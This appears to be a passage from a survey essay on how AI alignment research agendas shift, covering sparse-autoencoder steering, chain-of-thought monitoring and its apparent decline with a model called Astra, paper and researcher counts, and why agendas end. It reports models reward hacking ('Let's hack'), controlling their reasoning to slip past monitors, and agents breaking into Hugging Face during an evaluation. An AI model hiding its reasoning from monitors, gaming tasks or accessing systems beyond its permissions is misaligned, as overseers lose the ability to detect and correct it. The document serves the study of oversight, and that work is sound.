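- *Strength.* Wu and colleagues had chosen one steering strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths and chose the best for each feature separately, using different instructions to choose the strength and to score it.

Some of the results were odd but successful. For example, with a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a reminder to drink responsibly.

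When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original labels, the scores were about as low as those in the 2025 study, so better labels and selection probably made much of the difference. Wu and colleagues had also tried choosing features with labelled examples, without any benefit. But they had to find a feature for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen were free to keep only the concepts that matched a feature well. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that the best SAE features steer well, but a researcher who needs to control a particular concept may find that the SAE has no good feature for it.

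The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair either, because LoRA's score came from the 2025 study, which used the original concepts. Prompting improved with the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. Prompting still outperformed SAEs, and the new method failed to steer a Llama model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

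Other work has continued outside the safety laboratories. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) combined many SAE features to make a model ask a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, this worked better than a written instruction for five of the seven kinds of question, as judged by a language model. The method also steered a Llama model, using a newly trained SAE. The task is narrow, but SAEs beat at least a simple form of prompting on it.

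### Looking for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, proposed an explanation for SAEs' mixed record. In the tests that SAEs lost, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, add or remove. SAEs did better when researchers wanted to find out which concepts mattered. For example, researchers used them to look for features of news headlines that predicted reader engagement, and to study what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

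Probes have an advantage over SAEs on known concepts because SAEs lose some of the information in the original activations. Prompting benefits because developers train models to follow instructions. SAEs are better suited than either method to listing candidate concepts.

Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after seeing the results, so its fit with them is not a strong test. The distinction also rested on two main successes, one of them from a paper Movva led. The boundary has since become less clear, because Jørgensen and Hansen did fairly well with known concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues later revised the argument as *Position*, for the ICML machine-learning conference, and its title no longer includes the advice against using SAEs on known concepts.

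Nanda's team had come to a similar view. In his December talk, he called SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't expected. His team thinks researchers who already have a specific concept in mind will usually do better to collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

### Who stayed with SAEs

Anthropic kept using SAEs, mostly for this kind of discovery. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" for understanding behaviour that matters for safety. The company's researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for important active features, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts.

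This is slow work, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore tried averaging a model's activations over a whole conversation turn before training the SAE. In one test, the model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

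A language model judged both methods. Given the new features, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often contained exact words from the text. But it preferred the new features as a full description of the turn 77% of the time. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. They compare two kinds of SAE, so they don't show that either is better than having a language model read the transcript.

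In July 2026 Anthropic also published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which used a new tool called the Jacobian lens. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the tool measures how activations affect what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. The tool would presumably miss anything that influences a model without coming close to being put into words. The work shows that Anthropic was still trying to understand how a model's thinking is organised in general after DeepMind had moved towards specific tasks.

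Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, thinks the field overreacted. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he writes that people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply he should study something else. He calls SAEs the best attempt so far to identify the concepts a language model uses, and suggests ways to improve them, such as using earlier words to decide which features should be active. He has written papers on SAEs, which gives him a reason to defend them, but he admits they did not help with his own interpretability research.

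His account contains some evidence of herding. He attributes much of the earlier excitement to Nanda's charisma and to Nanda's mentoring of many young researchers, and he thinks opinion turned when DeepMind announced its withdrawal. The main negative studies were already public by then, so people who changed their minds after the announcement may have been following the team rather than the results. This is only one researcher's impression, and he doesn't say how many people left or what reasons they gave.

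DeepMind's decision to put less effort into SAEs without dismissing them still looks proportionate. Anyone who concluded that SAEs don't work at all went further than the team did, and further than the later tests justify.

### Evidence or aims

The groups that stayed and the group that left mostly agree about what SAEs can do now. Anthropic uses them to find unexpected features in a model, which is the use Nanda recommends. DeepMind's team also remained enthusiastic about using SAEs to uncover hidden scheming, although it thought enough people were already working on this.

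They disagree more about what interpretability should achieve. Garriga-Alonso wants to fully understand how language models think, and he believes finding their concepts is the only way to make progress. He therefore sees the faults of today's SAEs as a reason to build better ones. DeepMind's team no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering, so it responds to those faults by turning to another method. ARC's search for mechanistic explanations is closer to Garriga-Alonso's goal but doesn't depend on SAEs.

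Some of those who left kept the same aims. According to Garriga-Alonso, Lee Sharkey's group, which had helped introduce SAEs in 2022, abandoned them because of its views about how networks represent concepts. The group began trying to break down a model's weights instead of its activations, still seeking a detailed understanding of the whole network.

The disagreement about aims also depends partly on how much time researchers expect to have. Nanda told Wiblin that he saw no way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy systems at or above human level. His team accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time. A researcher who expects to have twenty years could therefore accept every negative result about SAEs and still reasonably choose to work on a better version.

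## New frontier models as triggers for changes of agenda

Researchers base their estimates of how much time they have partly on the newest models. A major release can change what they work on for three different reasons.

A new frontier model can be evidence about what advanced AI will be like. Someone who expected AI agents to think in ways nobody could read might change her mind when a leading model reasons in plain English. The model can also be something new to experiment on. A researcher who wants to study planning, for example, may have been waiting for a model that plans well enough. And a new model can bring money and attention to a topic, as employers create jobs and journalists take an interest.

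Only the first is updating on evidence in the strict sense. In the earlier formula for an agenda's worth, *p* × *V* − *C*, evidence changes *p*, the estimated chance of success, or *V*, the value of succeeding. A better object of study mostly lowers *C*, the resources the work requires. That is a sensible reason to move, but it isn't evidence that the agenda is sound. Money can attract people even if all three quantities stay the same, because a salary is a separate reason to move.

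### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In 2020, GPT-3 mattered most as evidence to researchers who had not already bet on deep learning. It also became something to study. OpenAI built its book-summarising and web-browsing models on it, while outsiders could send it prompts but couldn't examine its weights. Volunteers formed EleutherAI that year to build an open equivalent, and Cunningham and colleagues later trained their sparse autoencoders on its Pythia models. GPT-3 therefore helped an agenda that barely existed in 2020, though it gave no one a reason to think that agenda would work.

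ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed more people's expectations. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. He had just left Google and begun warning the public.

The channels can be hard to separate. MIRI moved into policy partly because its staff had grown more pessimistic and the public more receptive. For an organisation that wants an international agreement, public attention is also evidence that the plan might succeed.

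Researchers also used GPT-4 as a tool. OpenAI researchers had it write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, and researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) adopted the technique to score their features. In July 2023, after GPT-4's release, OpenAI also promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

### Reasoning that people could read

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, but showed users only a summary of it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that anyone could download and whose reasoning anyone could read. Researchers outside OpenAI could study R1 directly, whereas o1 had mainly been evidence that such models were possible.

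Tomek Korbak, who became one of the agenda's main advocates, describes the evidence in his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025). He says that ten years earlier, researchers expected agents to be black boxes that reasoned in "high dimensional vector spaces", so people would have been able to supervise only their behaviour. He thinks the field was lucky that models turned out to reason in language.

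The agenda that followed is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why it might work. The first is that models may tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which is useful but unreliable. The second is that they may need to write it out on hard tasks. In a transformer, information moves upwards through the layers and can return to an earlier layer only through a token the model has written. A model with 100 layers has 100 steps of processing per token, so a plan that needs thousands of sequential steps has to pass through the text.

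People had asked older models to think aloud too, but that text was under the same pressure to look harmless as any other output. Developers usually train reasoning models by grading only the final answer, so the reasoning is under less pressure to look harmless. Some models wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a task.

The paper had about forty authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. They included Hubinger, Nanda and Irving, who had worked on debate. People from several older agendas had found something they agreed on, but their agreement rested on largely the same few studies.

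Research on whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model really reached its answer, predates the reasoning models. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog lists two papers on the subject from July 2023. In January 2025, the month of R1's release, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* called the subject "important but underexplored". The next article listed on it appeared in March 2025, and several more followed by October. This timing fits the second channel well, because Anthropic's researchers already had the question and now had better models on which to study it.

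An early result was discouraging. In April 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Korbak and colleagues still published their position paper three months later. Their decision wasn't necessarily herding, because a model can use a hint without much thought, whereas a complicated sabotage plan would be hard to carry out without writing something down. They also said that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour.

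### A fragile opportunity

Korbak and colleagues listed four ways in which developers could lose the ability to monitor reasoning:

- *More reinforcement learning.* Models that learn mainly from whether their answers are right have less reason to keep writing readable English.
- *Training the reasoning directly.* Developers might reward reasoning that is shorter or more polite, and it might then reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.
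- *Indirect pressure.* The same weights write the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people can also change the reasoning.
- *New architectures.* Some designs let a model think for longer without writing anything.

They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. That October, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed two inexpensive measures: legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need).

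*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) set out a plan that would work only if the most advanced systems continued to resemble language models with readable reasoning, and if researchers could show that models could not cause a catastrophe without such reasoning. By stating these assumptions and inviting readers to bet on them in prediction markets, the roadmap made it easier to tell when its assumptions had failed than most alignment agendas do.

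### From reassurance to warning

The early measurements were encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of controllability, which is how often a model can change its reasoning text on request. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is good news because a model that can't control its reasoning text would struggle to disguise it.

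The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning as instructed 0.3% of the time when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. An earlier model, told not to write "XOR", noted that it had broken the rule and then used the word four more times. OpenAI titled its announcement *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

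Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported the opposite trend. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, controllability was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The three models took the same test, so their scores can be compared with each other, but not directly with the earlier 0.3%, because longer reasoning is harder to control.

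OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Most of the worrying results came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It considered Astra better aligned overall, with about half as many serious flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. However, if the monitor in that simulation relied partly on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could be because it missed more of Astra's misbehavior.

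The architecture may be part of the explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which passes information through some layers more than once before the model writes a token. A 100-layer model that uses each layer twice gets 200 steps per token without needing the memory of a model twice its size. This makes it cheaper to run and weakens the argument that hard thinking has to appear in the text.

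Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the number of steps in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the other model solved 10% of such tasks, for example, Astra would solve about 49%.

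### The argument since September 2026

Astra divided people who had agreed a year earlier. Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had both put their names to the 2025 paper, publicly disagreed about the new model (TNW, 2026). The paper had left room for disagreement by suggesting that developers considering an architecture with less readable reasoning could weigh the decision and record it in the documents published with the model. OpenAI did disclose the decline, so the dispute is largely about whether disclosure is enough.

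In early October OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all co-wrote the 2025 paper (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said he believed he was dismissed for raising concerns about monitorability. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It agreed with them that preserving monitorability would take a commitment from the whole industry. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But if employees come to think that criticism is risky, their silence will be poor evidence that they agree with the company.

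Later research has reached similar conclusions. In November, Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. They found that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. This soon weakened the reassurance from the March study, which had found that one kind of reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues call their measures imperfect, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at getting past monitors, according to Inc. Russia.

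Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a monitor missed 19% of Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the reasoning, Exame reports. A plausible explanation might lead the monitor to accept a bad action. OpenAI didn't say how many cases were involved, and reading the reasoning helped in other studies, so this is a weak reason to give up on monitoring.

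Some researchers have moved from using readable reasoning to trying to restore it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. This improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less readable. They avoid training against a monitor, which could teach a model to look innocent, but they still train the reasoning directly, which the 2025 paper had warned about.

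The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop being able to do its current job within a year, and that OpenAI has no promising backup. Monitoring therefore looks weaker as a long-term safeguard than it did in 2025. Researchers shouldn't necessarily abandon the agenda, though, because if companies keep relying on monitoring in the meantime, work that slows its decline may be worth more than before.

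### How an event study could separate shock from herding

An event study compares what happened around a dated event with what would probably have happened without it. To study the release of R1, researchers could compare an agenda it is relevant to, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, with one it isn't, such as protecting image classifiers from doctored pictures. Agent foundations would be a poor comparison, because the release might also drive people out of that field and so exaggerate the growth of monitoring.

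As an invented example, suppose 20 people started work on monitoring in the six months before the release and 80 in the six months after. In the comparison agenda, the number rose by half, from 40 to 60. Without the release, monitoring might also have grown by half, from 20 to 30, which leaves 50 newcomers to explain.

A common shock and herding could each produce all 50. To separate them, the study has to look at who moved early and who followed. Suppose 20 of the 80 started in the first three months, and the other 60 started later:

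| Researchers who had not joined in the first three months (invented counts) | Number | Joined later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked with an early mover | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Had not | 400 | 20 | 5% |

Everyone saw the release. If contact with early movers made no difference, 10 people (5%) in the first group would have joined instead of 40. Contact would then account for up to 30 of the 50 extra newcomers, and the release for at least 20.

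The 30 might not have copied anyone, though. Colleagues tend to share interests and employers, so the study should repeat the calculation for a period without a major release. If people with such contacts were always four times as likely to join, the pattern is weak evidence about R1's effect. Colleagues may also have shown them good results, which would count as learning. Some people without such contacts may have copied a famous laboratory, so the 20 could include herding too.

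The release date of o1 is also a poor cutoff for OpenAI's staff. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that Pachocki and a colleague saw the first convincing results from reasoning models in mid-2023, over a year before the release. Most of the study's "before" period would therefore fall after OpenAI's staff had seen the evidence. They might look like leaders whom everyone else copied, when they had only seen the evidence first. The study should leave them out or give them an earlier cutoff.

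A study that counted papers would also have to correct for the field's growth, since the ten conferences that Silva examined accepted 10,736 papers in 2023 and 20,160 in 2025.

Astra is a second event, and it points the other way: people who took up monitoring because models reasoned readably should now expect less from it. A study that counted only how many researchers stayed might miss this change, because the same news is a reason to start work on preserving readable reasoning. The study would have to count monitoring projects and preservation projects separately.

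### Did the Hugging Face incident change plans?

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident could affect research through the same channels as a model release. Much of what investigators learned about it came from the agents' chains of thought, which strengthened the practical case for being able to read them.

The clearest changes since then have been in how companies check their models. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its systems from within. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if the model tried to subvert its developers. The immediate prompt for the agreements was a pledge by Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Reuters'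 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies agreed to announce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which describes the July failure fairly well.

Most of the research plans are older than the incident. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to measure and protect monitorability a year earlier. For people who already expected such behaviour, the incident was a reason to do the same work sooner. It should have changed the minds of people who doubted that models would do such things outside artificial tests. But anyone who changed agenda that autumn could have been reacting to Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months after the attack.

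## What counts of papers, people and authors show

Most of the evidence so far concerns prominent researchers and laboratories. Counts of papers and staff can help show whether the wider field changed agendas with them, but are much weaker evidence of why.

### How the conference study worked

Silva's study of the growth in safety research also recorded the papers' topics. It covers 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or other machine learning, putting doubtful cases in one of the first two classes. Another version of the model, given a longer prompt, then assessed how central safety was to each of the 3,172 candidates. It removed papers that treated safety as a minor point and assigned a main topic to each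 of the remaining 2,182.

Silva then ran a different model on a sample. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper for the second stage in 98% of cases, and on whether safety or ethics was central enough in 85%. They also put 85% of papers in the same broad group of topics. One of the study's authors reviewed many of the disagreements by hand, but not those about topics. If the models disagreed at the same rate on the safety papers of 2025, the second model would put about 190 of them in a different group. That would have little effect on a group with hundreds of papers but could greatly change one with eight.

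The definition of safety matters even more. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, so an attack on a language model counts as safety, while a similar attack on an image classifier counts as reliability. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would have entered the safety literature while barely changing subject. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that included general robustness. Silva's first stage classified only 27% of their safety papers as safety, among those Silva could match.

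### Falling shares and rising counts

Silva reports topics as shares of all safety papers. The paper counts below follow from those shares and the yearly totals.

| Topic group | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 | Share of safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 | 17.6% to 0.6% | 0.09% to 0.04% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 417 | 55.9% to 32.5% | 0.27% to 2.1% |
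| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 6 | about 770 | 18% to 60% | 0.09% to 3.8% |

Someone who saw only the shares of safety papers might conclude that researchers had abandoned agent foundations and were leaving interpretability. But agent foundations produced slightly more papers in 2025 than in 2020, and interpretability produced 22 times as many. A topic's share depends on how fast the whole field grows:

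new share = old share × (growth of the topic / growth of the field)

The number of safety papers grew by a factor of 37.7 over these years and the number of interpretability papers by 21.9, so interpretability's share of safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. But its share of all accepted AI papers grew more than sevenfold.

Agent foundations would have needed about 226 papers in 2025 to keep its share, but it had only 37 in all six years, or about six a year. At these conferences, the number of theory papers stayed small and steady while the field grew with people working on other topics. This fits the earlier suggestion that newcomers chose different topics, and it is not evidence that the theorists left.

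The starting share is also uncertain, because there were only 34 safety papers in 2020 and Silva warns that shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50. If two of the six papers on agent foundations belonged in another group, its share that year would have been 12% instead of 17.6%. The decline would still be steep, but its exact size is uncertain.

The third row of the table combines several agendas, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), safeguards, and tests for dangerous abilities. Despite its name, the "capability control" part consists entirely of papers on alignment training. Silva describes the overall change as a move from understanding models to attacking and constraining them, and links it to the spread of chat models.

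The timing fits that explanation. Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, about when work prompted by ChatGPT would probably have got through peer review. But people who took up the subject because it had become popular would have produced the same jump.

Safety research was also concentrated, with interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training making up 72% of the papers. That could reflect herding, but it could also reflect what conferences accept. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, which are much easier to produce for an attack on a chatbot than for a theory of agency.

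### What the conferences miss

Silva's study leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, so it misses much of the history of alignment. ARC self-published its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), MIRI kept many results private, and DeepMind's interpretability team announced in an online post that it was withdrawing from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The study also begins in 2020, when MIRI was already giving up on its second research programme.

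Other literature reviews have similar gaps. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, found mainly through databases of peer-reviewed work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some communities do much of their work. The largest group of papers in their review dealt with noisy data and outliers, problems that barely feature in the agendas described here.

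A conference count can miss much of the research on AI control, which means designing safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them. Silva's study found two papers in six years whose main topic was control. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 22 outputs on control from roughly one year. The review includes blog posts and preprints, and Silva might have put some of its entries under another topic, but the gap is still large.

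Silva's topics are also too broad to test some of the accounts given so far. Interpretability, for example, includes SAEs, linear probes and most other ways of studying a model's internals. SAE research could stop entirely without changing the interpretability total if the same people moved to probes.

### How many people work on each agenda

Arb Research's review, the survey of roughly 70 agendas described at the start, was in its third year in 2025. Its categories are narrower than Silva's, and it gives an estimated number of full-time researchers for many of them.

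| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers, 2025 | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, which includes SAEs | 50–100 | 44 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 17 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 | 17 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 |

The figure for sparse coding is the most informative. Months after DeepMind's withdrawal, an estimated 50 to 100 people were still working on it, and Arb Research described its funders as "everyone, roughly". The field had clearly not dropped SAEs in 2025. Much of the year's work must have started before the withdrawal, though, so these figures can't rule out a later decline. The 44 outputs include *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of the main negative studies, so the count measures attention to the agenda, including from its critics.

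The entry on extracting latent knowledge supports the earlier point that work on ELK continued after the name fell out of use. The 20 to 40 people in this entry are separate from the one to ten in the survey's entry for ARC's own approach. Counting only ARC's agenda would miss most of the people trying to find out what models know but don't report.

These are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Some ranges are so wide that the number of control researchers could have fallen from 40 to 10 and stayed within its range.

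Comparing the estimates from year to year is harder still, because the categories kept changing:

- *SAEs* had no entry of their own in 2023, when the survey put about 80 people on ambitious mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They got one in 2024, and by 2025 it had become "sparse coding".
- *Prosaic alignment* had roughly 1,000 people in 2023. By 2025 the survey called this work "iterative alignment" and put it at more than 500 "in some sense". Anyone who subtracted one figure from the other would find a mass departure that probably never happened.
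- *Chain-of-thought monitoring* had a predecessor in 2023 called "externalised reasoning oversight", well before the reasoning models that made the subject popular. But the older plan included penalising models for dangerous-looking reasoning, which advocates of monitoring now warn against. The agenda changed its methods as well as its name.
- *Superalignment* had about 30 people in 2023. After OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, one of the reviewers and a reader disagreed about whether the agenda had ended or had moved to other staff.

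Emergent misalignment, by contrast, was new. Researchers discovered that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in many other ways. Arb Research says the agenda "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". The surprising result came before most of the researchers joined, as one would expect if people were learning from evidence. But we can't tell from this order how many of them joined because of the result and how many because of the excitement.

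### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics from twelve conferences. They used keywords to classify authors as safety, ethics or mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category, significantly more than when the labels were shuffled at random.

The two communities may be less separate than that figure suggests, because 51% of these authors were in the mixed category. The few links between the communities depended heavily on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 300 best-connected authors, the share of links within a category rose above 90%.

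These figures describe the division between safety and ethics. They cannot show whether alignment researchers copy one another, because the study treats all of safety as a single group. The study would count a DeepMind researcher who worked with a DeepMind colleague the same as one who worked with a stranger at a rival company.

The separation makes ethics a rough comparison group for the effect of ChatGPT, which both communities saw. In Silva's data, ethics papers rose only from 4.6% to 6.0% of all accepted papers between 2020 and 2025, and their mix of topics stayed much the same. Safety's share grew about thirteenfold, and its mix of topics shifted a great deal. Chatbots evidently did not affect all research on AI's harms equally. They may have mattered more to safety researchers, or safety may have had more new money and jobs. Silva's definition also favoured work on the most capable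 models. Copying within safety is another possible explanation, but this comparison can't separate its effect from the others.

### Who checks the results

Independent checks can stop researchers from building on a mistake. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for such checks in a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on reinforcement learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

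Ten papers are too few to establish how rare such checks are. When a study finds no cases among *n* papers, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie uses is:

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

The pilot found no citations of an independent check in ten alignment papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 27.8%. Even if one alignment paper in ten cited such a check, a sample of ten would contain none about 35% of the time. Navaie is working on a study of at least 30 papers, with two people judging each paper instead of one. If 30 papers also contained none, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

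The pilot also doesn't show whether anyone checks alignment research, because other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, too late for the original paper to cite them. Researchers did test SAEs independently, for example, but those tests appear in later papers. A better measure would count how many of a set of influential claims had survived an outside test two years later.

Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some detail, so readers often learned what might be wrong with a result even when nobody outside the team had checked.

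### Which signs of learning these data can test

Of the six signs of learning described earlier, these data are most useful for checking whether some informed people stayed. Arb Research's figures show that many people continued with SAEs, and its lists of names and outputs identify some of them, so a reader can look up their reasons.

Co-authorship records could also help show whether groups reached a result independently. Someone would need to repeat Roytburg and Miller's analysis within alignment and mark which researchers had worked together before they published similar findings or left the same agenda.

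The data are much worse at showing whether people left after a result or after an announcement. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and DeepMind's withdrawal came in the same year, so yearly figures can't show which of them a departure followed, and a conference paper may describe work that began long before either. The figures also can't show whether a move was in proportion to the evidence, because Silva's categories are too broad and Arb Research's ranges too wide to measure the move.

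Counts cannot show whether researchers said in advance what would change their minds, or whether they had ignored the same evidence for years. That requires reading what they wrote at the time. A good study would follow the same researchers from month to month, recording what they worked on and the reasons they gave. An easy first step would be to compare the names listed under each agenda in successive surveys, although a missing name may only mean that the reviewers left someone out.

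## Agendas dropped without being refuted

An agenda can disappear from surveys and publication counts even though nobody has shown it was wrong. Researchers seldom refute an agenda outright, partly because of how experiments work and partly because an alignment agenda relies on predictions about systems that don't exist yet.

### Why refutation is rare

No experiment tests an agenda in isolation. The result of DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests also depended on the particular model and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) it used, the labels on the prompts and how the team scored its probes. Someone who still believed in SAEs could blame any of these for the disappointing result.

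In an established science, such excuses become less believable as they accumulate. *Disagreements about Alignment* gives the hypothetical example of scientists who blame one failure on a warped lens and the next on faulty measurements. If each excuse has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that three in a row are all true is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But alignment researchers can explain every failure with the same excuse, that the models they tested may have been too weak or too unlike the systems that matter. Critics can dismiss successes for the same reason.

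In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by its record over time instead of by any one test. On his account, a programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its researchers refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of lesser assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong.

When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. A research programme is progressive if its repairs predict something new and some of those predictions come true, as with Neptune, and degenerating if they predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing, as with Vulcan.

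The hard core of sparse autoencoder (SAE) research is the assumption that a model's activations are made up of readable features, few of which are active at once. The programme is progressing if researchers fix a flaw in SAEs and the new version then succeeds at a task that no earlier SAE could do, and degenerating if each new version only improves the score it was designed to improve. Mathematical agendas can progress without experiments when a definition implies results that nobody built into it, as the logical induction criterion did.

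Lakatos's test has two weaknesses here. A programme can be progressive as science and still do nothing for safety. The test also has no time limit. Lakatos thought people could reasonably continue with a degenerating programme, provided they were honest about its record, because some programmes recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit can never give anyone grounds to stop. This is a serious problem for researchers who think they have only a few years.

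### How agendas end

Since refutation is rare, most agendas end in other ways, and these differ in what they tell outsiders about the idea.

| What happens | Example | What outsiders can infer about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| The founder leaves | Christiano leaves OpenAI in 2021, and amplification loses its main advocate there | Little, unless the founder gives a reason |
| The employer dissolves the team | OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2024 | Almost nothing |
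| The money stops | ARC's contest for ELK proposals, 2022 | Little, if the sponsor always meant it to be short |
| Something else looks better | DeepMind's team and SAEs, 2025 | It seems less promising than the alternative |
| Time seems too short | MIRI and agent foundations, 2024 | It is slow, which doesn't make it wrong |
| The name changes | "Friendly AI" becomes alignment | Nothing |
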